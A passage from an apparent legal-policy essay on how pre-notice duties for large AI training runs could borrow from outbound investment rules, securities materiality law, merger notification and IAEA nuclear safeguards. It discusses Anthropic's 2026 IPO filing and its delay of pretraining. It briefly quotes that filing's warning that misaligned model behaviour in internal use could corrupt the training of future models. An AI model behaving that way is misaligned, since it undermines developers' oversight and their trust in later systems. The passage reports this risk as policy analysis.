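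### Investment in someone else's AI plans

The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule (31 CFR part 850), which took effect on 2 January 2025, restricts what Americans may finance in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. An American investor must either stay out of a deal or notify the Treasury, depending on what the Chinese company or joint venture is developing.

| AI system under development | American investor's position |
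|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by its developer for such use | May not invest |
| Designed for such uses, though not exclusively, and outside the prohibited categories | Must notify |
| Intended by its developer for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots, and outside the prohibited categories | Must notify |
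| Trained with more than 10^23 operations, and outside the prohibited categories | Must notify |

The rule combines compute thresholds with intent tests, and either can be enough. A deal involving a modest model can therefore be notifiable, or even unlawful, because of how the Chinese developer intends to use the model. The duty falls on the American investor, so its legal position depends on what it knows about the developer's intentions.

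The Treasury Department's *Knowledge* (2024) defines knowledge in three ways. The first two, actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability, largely follow export control rules, and both extend to future events. The third is "reason to know of a fact or circumstance's existence". The Treasury lists it separately, so it evidently adds something to the other two. Under section 850.104, an investor who fails to make a reasonable and diligent inquiry may be treated as having had reason to know. Officials consider, for example, whether the investor questioned the company, sought contractual assurances and checked public information. An investor should therefore make inquiries before every deal that might be covered, whereas an exporter generally has to investigate only after seeing a red flag.

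The third part omits the words "future occurrence", so read literally it covers only facts that already exist. An investor might therefore argue that it cannot have "reason to know" that a company will train a large model next year. But the company may already have a plan to train the model. If a rule makes that plan the relevant fact, an investor can have reason to know about it today.

The Treasury's rule covers an American who enters a joint venture with a Chinese partner while knowing that the venture "will engage, or plans to engage" in a listed activity. If the venture plans to train a model with 5 × 10^23 operations, the American must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal, even if training has not begun. If the plan is for 2 × 10^25 operations, the American may not enter the venture. The rule also covers buying land or other assets in China if the buyer knows or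 intends that the purchase will result in a new AI business there.

For an ordinary purchase of shares, coverage depends on whether the company already engages in a listed activity. The rule defines "develop" broadly enough to include design work, so a start-up that is designing a large model may already be covered. But the compute thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a system, and for a planned model that figure is still a forecast. The joint venture wording is clearer because it refers directly to plans.

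Congress revised the programme in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the Act largely keeps the existing prohibitions and notification requirements, but its changes take effect only when the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by 13 March 2027. The Act also expands the programme, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act codifies and expands outbound investment rules*, and Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* lists the additions, which include Russia, Iran and other countries, high-performance computing, and a process for finding deals that investors did not report. As of early December 2026, the Treasury does not appear to have issued the new regulations, and the existing rule remains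 in force.

### When the plans are the developer's own

These tests mostly judge what a company knows about someone else. An exporter cannot observe a customer's internal decisions, so the law allows it to draw conclusions from suspicious orders and evasive answers. A developer reporting its own training run doesn't need such clues, because it has the budget, the design and the people who made the decision. The important question is when this information amounted to knowledge. The developer would estimate its own compute instead of questioning a customer, but a rule would still need to forbid self-blinding, since a developer could decline to write an estimate down.

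A knowledge test could apply even before a developer had formed a firm intention. Suppose the board in the example has approved every large training run the research team has proposed. In February the head of research may already be aware of a high probability that the board will approve the next one on 1 March. If that person's knowledge counts as the company's, notice could be due before the vote. Developers could fairly object that they would be reporting a proposal the board could still reject. A drafter could avoid this by requiring notice only once the developer has approved a project and knows it will cross the threshold.

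Timing is a greater difficulty. Under an end-use control, investigators have to show what an exporter knew when it shipped the goods. If the goods left in September, it usually does not matter whether the exporter learned the decisive fact in March or August. Under a duty to report within 15 days of gaining knowledge, that date determines whether the report was late. Investigators would have to establish when scattered estimates and conversations became knowledge, which is much harder than showing that someone knew by a certain date.

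An AI rule could forbid a developer to start a run that it knows will exceed 10^26 operations unless it reported the run at least 60 days earlier. This would keep the question of knowledge simpler, because investigators would only have to show what the developer knew when it started training. In the example, training starts on 1 September 2027, so the report would be due by 3 July. The drawback is that a developer that decided in August to enlarge a smaller run above the threshold would have to wait or ask for an exemption. The duty to report would then become a short ban on training, and some of the objections to licensing would apply.

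How much certainty the law requires should also depend on the consequences of having knowledge. An exporter that has knowledge may lose a sale or wait months for a licence, so it seems fair to require awareness of a high probability. A developer that reports a run can still go ahead with it, which supports a lower standard for reports, such as more likely than not, provided the agency can handle notices about runs that never happen.

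Export law already has a rule for keeping such notices up to date. BIS's provision on false statements treats every statement made to the agency as continuing in effect, so anyone who has made one must report a change in a material fact or intention. They must do so immediately after receiving information that would lead a "reasonably prudent person" to know that the change has occurred "or may occur in the future". If the example developer had reported 1.2 × 10^26 operations in March and the team reduced the run to 9.9 × 10^25 in June, it would have to correct its notice. The duty could apply even earlier, when the team was seriously considering the cut. AI developers change their designs often, so a duty to correct a notice only after a decision that moves a run across the threshold would be easier for them to follow.

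A closer precedent for reporting one's own plans comes from federal subsidies for chip factories. A company that accepts this money must notify the Commerce Department of planned transactions that would significantly expand its chip production in China or certain other countries. The programme's definition of acting knowingly, in eCFR's *Knowingly*, is almost identical to the export-control one. A recipient agrees to report its plans in return for public money, which makes the duty easier to justify than one imposed on every company in an industry. The government could attach a similar condition to federal land or computing provided for AI development, but a developer that used neither would not have to report.

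## Securities law: when an uncertain plan becomes material

Export controls depend on how sure a company is that something will happen, while securities law also considers how much the event would matter. Listed companies plan mergers, factories and products, many of which come to nothing, and courts have had to decide which plans are important to investors.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, but a company in the United States may generally keep a material fact secret unless a separate rule requires disclosure. For example, it could lawfully keep quiet about a plan that would double its share price, as long as no official form requires it to disclose the plan, its silence does not make its other statements misleading, and neither the company nor its insiders trade on the secret.

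### Material facts and the duty to disclose them

The modern definition of materiality comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought about a third of TSC's voting shares and wanted to acquire its assets. A TSC shareholder complained that the documents for the shareholders' vote left out facts about National's influence over TSC. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low and would lead nervous managers to bury shareholders in trivial information. It held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important, because it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

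The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) shows that materiality has little legal effect by itself. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and Macquarie's shares fell 41%.

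An investor sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, arguing that the company had broken a separate disclosure rule, Item 303, by not discussing the cap. The Court held unanimously that the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 covers lies and half-truths but not "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing on a subject. Investors can sue over a missing Item 303 disclosure under that part of the rule only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can still enforce Item 303. Investors can also sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 when a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, leaves out a required material fact.

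If a listed AI developer secretly postpones its next model and says nothing about its schedule, investors probably have no claim under this part of Rule 10b-5, however important the delay is. They may have a strong claim if the chief executive tells them that development is on schedule.

### Secret merger talks in *Basic v. Levinson*

The leading case on uncertain plans is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). In September 1976 Combustion Engineering began talking to the officers and directors of Basic, another manufacturer, about a merger. A Combustion strategic plan from that October included the objective "Acquire Basic Inc. $30 million." During 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger negotiations. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, saying the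 denials had kept the share price down.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree in principle on the price and structure of the deal. It considered three reasons for this rule and found none persuasive. The first was that talks often collapse, so news of them could give investors false hope. The Court answered, quoting an appeals court, that this "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that a merger may fail. The second was that secrecy helps companies complete deals. The Court replied that this might bear on *when* a company must disclose something but not on whether investors would find it important. The third was that a clear line is easy for managers to follow. The Court agreed, but thought that any single event would cover too many cases or too few.

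The Court also rejected the appeals court's view that a denial made the talks material even if they would otherwise have been too trivial to matter. It adopted a test from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a 1968 appeals court decision about a mining company whose insiders bought shares after a test hole in Ontario gave remarkable results but before the public knew. Under that test, materiality depends on the probability that an event will occur and its expected magnitude for the company as a whole. An AI developer's small experiments resemble the test hole, because good results can be valuable news long before anyone builds the model.

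A court judges the probability of a merger by looking for signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the principals. It judges magnitude by the size of the two companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price. No single event short of completing the deal is necessary or sufficient to make merger talks material. For a planned model, a board vote, a chip reservation and a training schedule would be comparable evidence of probability, and revenue forecasts would be evidence of magnitude.

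The Court did not decide whether Basic's talks were material, and sent the case back to the lower courts. The earlier decisions it cited show how much depends on the facts. One court found talks material although the merger was less than probable, and another found other talks material four months before an agreement in principle. But an offer to negotiate that the target never acknowledged and the bidder withdrew two days later was immaterial.

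The Court also noted that silence is not misleading without a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. A company that wants to keep its plans private therefore has to avoid denying them. In 2018 a federal appeals court applied this rule to the energy company Williams, which had announced a plan to merge with an affiliate and then held preliminary talks with a competitor. The court found no duty to disclose those talks, because Williams had said nothing inconsistent with them, and also found them immaterial under *Basic* (Westlaw, 2018).

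### Weighing probability against magnitude

Suppose a developer worth $400 billion plans a model that would raise its value by $40 billion if it completed the project. A simple way to combine probability and magnitude is to multiply them:

expected effect = chance of completion × change in value

| Chance of completion | Expected effect | As a share of a $400 billion company | As a share of a $4 trillion company |
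|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8 billion | 2% | 0.2% |
| 70% | $28 billion | 7% | 0.7% |

No court has fixed a percentage at which a plan becomes material. A lawyer would worry more about the 7% case than the 2% case but could not call the 2% case safe. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an advisory committee's view that no one can translate materiality into "a numerical formula". Accountants often use 5% as a rule of thumb for errors in financial statements, but in 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies not to rely on it exclusively. The multiplication helps organise the evidence, but courts don't have to use it.

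The last column shows a weakness of the test for safety purposes. The same model with the same chance of completion matters a tenth as much, relative to size, to a company ten times as large. A technology giant could treat a project as routine when a specialist laboratory would have to consider the same project carefully before speaking to investors, although the danger to the public would be the same.

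A fact must alter the total mix of information to be material, so materiality also depends on what investors already expect. If they give the $40 billion model a 50% chance, the company's market value should already include about $20 billion for it. News that the chance is 70% would add $8 billion, or 2% of a $400 billion company, while news of a cancellation would remove all $20 billion, or 5%. Investors assume that a leading AI developer is always working on its next model, so the existence of a plan may be less material than its size, a large delay or its cancellation.

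### American rules that ask about the future

Several SEC rules require companies or investors to disclose things that have not yet happened. The broadest is Item 303 of Regulation S-K, a set of instructions for company filings. As quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court, it covers "known trends or uncertainties" that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on revenue or income. The SEC treats "reasonably likely" as a lower standard than "more likely than not".

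In 1989, the SEC told managers to ask first whether a known trend, commitment or event is likely to happen. If they cannot conclude that it is not likely, they must assume it will happen and disclose it unless they decide that a material effect is not reasonably likely. Uncertainty therefore favours disclosure. The SEC also said that *Basic*'s balancing test did not apply to Item 303, because the item has its own test. But it let companies omit preliminary merger talks that they did not otherwise have to disclose, if they believed publicity would endanger the deal.

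Item 303 also requires a company to describe its material cash needs, such as commitments to buy equipment, and the general purpose of those needs. A large training project may therefore first appear in a filing as a sum of money for computing capacity. That part of the item does not require the company to identify the model or give its training compute. The company also does not have to make the disclosure until its next periodic report, which could come weeks or months after the decision.

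Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must generally file a Schedule 13D within five business days, unless they qualify for a shorter form meant mainly for passive investors. The filer must describe any "plans or proposals" that would lead to specified changes, such as a merger, a large sale of assets or new directors, and must update the form within two business days of a material change. In *Azurite v. Amster* (1995), a federal appeals court held that investors need not disclose preliminary considerations, exploratory work or tentative plans.

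An investor must file the form even if they have no plans, because the trigger is a shareholding that is easy to measure. An AI law could similarly require everyone with more than a certain amount of computing power to state their plans for large training runs, or that they have none. Like the quarterly schedule in the 2024 federal proposal, this would largely avoid disputes about when a plan began.

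Form 8-K requires a company to announce, among other events, that it has signed a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business, and to do so within four business days. The agreement has to be binding, because in 2004 the SEC dropped a proposal to include non-binding letters of intent. A developer's board vote would not require this announcement, but a chip contract might, such as when the company depends heavily on the contract or is buying equipment worth more than 15% of its fixed assets. A company that only reassigns chips it already owns has no such agreement to announce.

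### The safe harbour for forecasts

Companies would say little about the future if investors could sue over every forecast that turned out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 therefore protects listed companies from some private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, including statements of management's plans. This safe harbour applies if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also applies if the statement was immaterial, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

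The safe harbour can protect a forecast, such as "we expect to start training in January", but not a statement of present fact, such as "we have reserved the chips". The Act also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO) and does not protect companies against SEC enforcement. It imposes no duty to update a forecast, whereas export law does.

A safe harbour would suit early reports on AI because a developer might otherwise give the vaguest forecast it could. A law could protect a developer if its model turned out stronger than the developer had predicted in good faith, while still punishing developers that hid their internal forecasts.

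### Europe's rule on intermediate steps

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, by contrast, creates a general duty to disclose. A listed company must publish, as soon as possible, any inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would be likely to have a significant effect on the share price. The main disputes are therefore about when information becomes precise enough and when the company may delay publication.

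The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed when a company must disclose an uncertain plan in *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012), under an earlier directive. In spring 2005 Jürgen Schrempp, the head of the carmaker DaimlerChrysler, began to consider leaving before his contract ended. He told the chairman of the supervisory board in May, and other senior people learned of the plan over the following weeks. On 28 July the supervisory board agreed to his departure and the company announced it. The share price rose sharply. Markus Geltl, who had sold shares before the announcement, argued that the company should have disclosed the plan earlier.

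The Court held in *Geltl* that an intermediate step, such as Schrempp's conversation with the chairman, could itself be inside information. A future event could also be precise enough if there was a "realistic prospect" that it would occur, judged on all the facts at the time. The Court did not require a high probability, but it held that a larger effect on the share price could not lower the probability needed to meet this test. The size of the effect counts only once the event has a realistic prospect, whereas under *Basic* an unlikely event can be material because its consequences would be enormous.

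The Market Abuse Regulation adopted the principle that an intermediate step can be inside information. A company could delay disclosure if publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, the delay was unlikely to mislead the public, and it could keep the information confidential. Managers therefore had to decide, for each step of a long negotiation, whether it was already inside information and whether the company met the conditions for delay.

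The EU has since narrowed the duty. Since 5 June 2026, a company in a protracted process has had to publish only the final event, as soon as possible after it occurs. The change was made by an amendment in the Listing Act, a 2024 package meant to make stock markets more attractive to companies. The legislature reasoned that early news of a provisional step could mislead investors instead of helping them value the shares. It also wanted to reduce companies' costs and their uncertainty about when to publish.

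The American Court rejected much the same arguments in *Basic*, but the two positions are compatible. The American judges were deciding whether information was important, and said that arguments about premature disclosure concerned the duty to disclose. The EU changed that duty but kept its definition of inside information. An intermediate step can still be inside information, so people who know about it may not trade on it. The company must keep a list of those people, keep the step confidential, and publish promptly if it leaks.

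Under the new rule, it can still be hard to tell when an AI developer's plan becomes final. A board's approval of a training run could be the final event in a decision about the budget, or an intermediate step towards releasing a model. The Listing Act requires the European Commission to draw up a non-exhaustive list of final events and specify when companies should disclose each one. An AI law could include a similar list, with events such as budget approval and the start of pretraining.

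### Anthropic as a listed company

These rules now apply to Anthropic, whose main business is frontier AI. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest IPO on record raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its prospectus had become public on 26 October as part of its registration statement, Form S-1. The risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's IPO (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

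The filing discusses future models mainly as a source of risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour in internal use could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models". Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure its models' alignment might decline, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings describe a general danger, and the filing does not appear to give a start date or compute figure for the next model.

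Securities disclosure does give some information about overall plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. He interprets the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and concludes that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. A reader could learn from this how much the company planned to spend and where its research was heading, but not when the next large training run would start.

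On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He did so in an essay that also proposed new AI laws. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. Regulators and rivals thus learned about a month ahead that a frontier run was due to begin, but only because the company had chosen to explain a change of plan.

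American securities law probably did not require an announcement that day. Form 8-K has no item for a delayed training run, and under Item 303 the company could generally wait until its next periodic report to disclose a material effect on revenue. The answer would be different if the company had previously given investors a November date and was still relying on it. If the company had decided on the delay before its IPO, there could also have been a question under section 11 about whether the registration statement was complete.

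Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. They closed 15.86% higher, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The rise does not by itself establish that investors welcomed the delay, or even that the timing of a training run is material.

The price movement is weak evidence for either conclusion. The shares had also risen by about 11% on the previous trading day, and on 24 November they had fallen below their IPO price of $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The essay also contained news besides the delay, including the transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security work. In court, experts try to isolate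 an announcement's effect by comparing the price change with the share's normal movements, usually over many months, but Anthropic had completed only six trading days.

### What a safety version would need

Securities law already produces some safety information, because a disaster would also harm shareholders. But it covers harm to other people only to the extent that the harm would affect investors through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus for risks to the public. A developer that keeps its shares private generally owes the public no periodic reports, which leaves another large gap in the present system.

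A safety version of the test would replace the reasonable investor with a reasonable regulator. A fact about a planned model would be material if there were a substantial likelihood that the regulator would consider it important in deciding, for example, whether to prepare tests or examine the developer's security. The regulator's existing knowledge would count as part of the total mix of information. An agency that already knew the size and date of a run might not need another report about a small change in its schedule, but would want to know that the developer had halved its security budget. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target, and a regulator would have an even stronger reason to ask.

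Replacing the effect on the share price with harm would be the hardest substitution to make, because a court can look at how the price moved when news came out, but there is no comparable daily measure of danger. Multiplying probability by harm also gives awkward results when the possible harm is extreme. A 0.01% chance of $10 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as a 50% chance of $2 billion. If a developer cannot rule out very small chances of catastrophe, almost every large project becomes material, and the agency receives the flood of trivial reports that worried the Court in *TSC*.

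*Geltl* suggests a way to limit this. The probability that a developer will train a planned model is separate from the probability that the trained model will cause serious harm. A law could require a realistic prospect of training before any duty arose, however dangerous the model might be. It could then weigh the likelihood and severity of harm for projects that met this test. Developers would not have to report speculative ideas, but they might have to report a training run that had chips and a budget, even if disaster was unlikely.

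The EU's reasons for dropping intermediate steps apply less strongly to a confidential report. An agency will not sell shares because a provisional plan has changed, and it can ask the developer what a forecast means. Early reports would therefore be less likely to mislead their readers.

Finally, the law would have to impose a duty to report, because a definition of materiality would not create one. It could require a developer to notify an agency within 15 days of approving a training run above a stated amount of compute, and to include every material fact about expected harm and security. The compute threshold would exclude small experiments, and materiality would determine only what the report had to contain. A developer could still dispute whether a particular forecast was material, but it would have to file even if it had no material facts to report.

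## Merger control and nuclear safeguards: two established duties of prior notice

Merger control and nuclear safeguards both require advance notice of plans, which securities law rarely does. Companies must tell the US government about most large mergers before completing them. States must normally tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, about a new plant before it starts to operate. Both duties date from the 1970s, and companies and governments have since tried many ways to avoid them.

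### Which mergers companies must report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 covers large mergers and large purchases of shares or assets. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the parties must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, generally for 30 days, before closing the deal. The wait is meant to let officials examine a deal before the companies combine, because separating them afterwards is slow and costly.

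The Act's filing requirement depends first on the value of the deal. Under the 2026 figures in Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds*, a deal worth $133.9 million or less needs no filing. A deal worth more than $535.5 million needs one whatever the size of the parties, unless an exemption applies. For deals between those values, the parties generally have to file only if one has at least $267.8 million in annual sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million. The FTC adjusts these amounts every year for growth in gross national product, so that economic growth does not gradually extend the requirement to smaller deals. An AI law could adjust its compute threshold on a similar schedule, though probably downwards.

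*November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 2,555 deals reported to the agencies in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Officials let most deals proceed and send a small share of companies a "second request" for more documents, which extends the wait. In December 2026 the FTC and several states sued to stop Cintas, which rents out work uniforms, from buying its rival UniFirst. Both companies had certified two months earlier that they had substantially complied with such a request. The few companies covered by the 2024 AI reporting proposal would have created little work by comparison, even if many of their notices had concerned abandoned training runs.

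### A signed document and a sworn intention

Companies need more than an idea for a deal before they can file. Under section 803.5 in eCFR's *Transmittal Rules*, each party to a negotiated deal must swear that the parties have signed a contract, an agreement in principle or a letter of intent, and that it intends in good faith to complete the deal. The signed document is evidence that a plan exists, and because the statement is sworn, anyone who files on a sham plan can be punished for lying.

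The Act forbids the parties to close until they have filed and waited, but it sets no deadline for filing after they sign, so delaying the filing only delays the closing. Nobody has to establish on what day the talks became a plan, the question that troubled the Supreme Court in *Basic*. The 60-day wait suggested earlier for AI training runs would have the same advantage.

A buyer that plans to buy shares on the open market, without any agreement with the company that issued them, must notify the company and swear that it intends in good faith to make the purchase. The examples in section 803.5 show how definite the intention has to be. A buyer may state that it intends to acquire more than $50 million of shares (a figure the FTC adjusts for growth) and might go up to 50% of the company. But a notice that it "may acquire 100 percent" depending on market conditions is deficient, and so is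 an offer for "up to 55 percent", because neither commits the buyer to reaching any threshold. Under the same approach, an AI developer could not file a notice for "up to" 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have to state that it intended to exceed 10^26.

A developer that trains a model on its own chips has no counterparty, so it has no letter of intent. The closest equivalent would be a board resolution approving the training run, with a sworn statement from an officer that the company intends to carry it out. A resolution is weaker evidence, because no second company holds a copy and the developer can revoke it without breaking a promise to anyone.

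Merger notices also expire. A buyer that has not crossed the threshold within a year after the waiting period ends must file again before crossing it. Neither the EU's guidelines on AI nor the 2024 American proposal included an expiry date, though one would remove abandoned projects from the file without further paperwork.

### Deals arranged to avoid a filing

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Section 801.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), requires officials to disregard any transaction or device used to avoid the Act and to apply the law to the substance of the deal.

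In July 2026 the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech agreed to pay $12 million to settle a case under this rule. Two years earlier Edwards had bought JC Medical, which was testing a heart valve, from Genesis for $115 million plus later milestone payments. The reporting threshold was then $119.5 million. According to the FTC, Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis as part of the same arrangement, which brought the total to at least $140 million. One day after the purchase, Edwards tried to buy JC Medical's only competitor. Edwards and Genesis deny wrongdoing.

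The FTC found the unreported purchase while investigating that second deal, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. If Edwards had not also tried to buy the competitor, the agency might never have examined the first purchase. A rule that disregards artificial structures helps only once officials know there is something to examine.

HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) argues that the rule does not prevent parties from pricing a deal just below the threshold, even expressly to avoid filing, because they really have bought less than the threshold amount. On that view, the problem for Edwards was the extra $25 million, not the $115 million price.

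The FTC's staff have proposed a broader test, after a case in which Toshiba sold its medical business to Canon through a temporary holding company. They ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying a filing. Toshiba's aim of getting the money before its financial year ended in March 2016 may have been legitimate, but it could do so only by delaying the filing. A structure chosen for an unrelated tax benefit would pass the test even if it also avoided a filing.

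A deal between two AI chip companies is harder to classify. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running trained models, and hired its founder and core engineers. The FTC's filing office has long held that neither a non-exclusive licence nor the hiring of staff counts as buying assets, so the parties apparently did not file. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that the deal was structured to avoid merger review. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, because Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, and the licence has real economic substance. An anti-avoidance rule for AI would similarly have to specify which ways of dividing or relabelling a training run are genuine.

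### Fines and the fight over the form

A company that closes a deal without a required filing risks a fine of up to $53,088 a day, according to the law firm Akerman, writing after a settlement in August 2026. Agencies normally raise such fines for inflation each January, but *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026) told them to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented officials from collecting price data for October 2025. A full year of violation could cost about $19.4 million. If an AI law copied the daily rate and counted only the 35 days of the example run, the maximum fine would be less than $1.9 million, which would hardly deter a company able to pay for 100,000 chips.

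Repeated violations can bring much larger fines. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with the investment firm KKR, which the government accused of violations in at least 16 deals. In eight of them, KKR allegedly altered documents before submitting them, although its executives had repeatedly certified that its filings complied with the law. Sworn certification does not guarantee that a report is true, but if the report is false, prosecutors have a false document and the name of the person who signed it.

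The agencies have also had trouble asking for more information. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer form, its first major revision since the programme began. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026. Steptoe's *Back to Pre-2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino Rules and Form Following Fifth Circuit Order* reports that the judge found the new rules unnecessary, arbitrary and beyond the FTC's authority. On 19 March an appeals court refused to suspend that decision, so the FTC returned to the old form, though it still accepts the longer one. The appeal has been on hold since 26 May while the agency considers a new proposal, which it hoped to publish by the end of the year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update*.

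The 2024 rule behind that form added a requirement that companies that filed before signing a final agreement submit a dated document describing the whole deal in sufficient detail. The FTC evidently thought that officials could learn too little from a letter of intent alone. An AI agency that received a one-line notice of a training run would soon have the same problem. The Texas decision suggests that Congress should specify the report's contents in advance instead of leaving the agency to add them later.

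### When a state must declare a nuclear plant

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, so that the agency can check that none goes into weapons. The state must supply design information for each new plant, which inspectors use to decide, for example, where to put cameras and how to measure the material. Article 42 of the standard agreement requires this information as early as possible before nuclear material enters the plant. The exact deadline is in Code 3.1 of a separate technical document called the Subsidiary Arrangements.

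The original 1976 version of Code 3.1 required a state to provide the design information normally no later than 180 days before the plant was first due to receive nuclear material. A state could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA. (Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.) In 1992, after inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA's board called for earlier notice. Under the modified code, a state must provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build the plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first.

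The original code counts back from a physical event, while the modified code counts from a decision. The two dates can be many years apart for a nuclear plant, but the gap may be tiny for an AI model. In the worked example, 180 days before the start of pretraining is 5 March 2027, four days after the board's vote. The original code's approach would therefore give almost as much warning of this run as the modified code's, with a date that is easier to prove. However, a developer that decided on a run only a month ahead would already have missed the deadline, unless the law required it to delay the run.

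### Iran and the modified code

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant had not received nuclear material, so under the original code Iran could argue that the plant's design information was not yet due. Iran accepted the modified code in an exchange of letters in February 2003. Other states with significant nuclear activities had already accepted it.

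In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 1976 version. It argued that its parliament had never ratified the change, so it had been applying the modified code voluntarily. In reports to the board, the IAEA's director general replied that under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement the Subsidiary Arrangements can change only if both sides agree, and that the agreement contains no mechanism for suspending them.

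The IAEA's legal adviser gave the board a more cautious opinion in March 2009. He considered Iran's conduct inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements but found it hard to call that conduct a breach of the safeguards agreement. Article 42 is broadly worded, and for many years the agency had accepted the original code as a proper way to implement it. Because the deadline was in a secondary document, the IAEA could improve it without renegotiating the treaty, but a state that ignored the new deadline could more easily deny breaking the treaty.

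On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had already been watching the site, at Fordow. Iran said that it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007 and expected to start operating it in 2011. On those dates, the original code required no design information before July 2010, so Iran could present its letter as early notice, but under the modified code the letter was about two years late.

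The date of the decision was also in dispute. In November 2009 the director general reported that satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Several governments alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. A decision that year would have come before the suspension, when even Iran accepted that the modified code applied. The IAEA maintained that Iran should have reported the plant whichever date was correct. But if Iran's legal argument had been right, the case would have depended on when officials in Tehran made a decision they had good reason to conceal.

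Iran applied the modified code again from January 2016, under its nuclear deal with six world powers, and stopped in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on grounds other than the modified code, and Iran announced a third enrichment plant the same day. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, before inspectors had visited the new site. In July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. At the start of 2026, much as in 2007, the IAEA held that the modified code still bound Iran, and Iran did not apply it.

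### Why merging companies usually file

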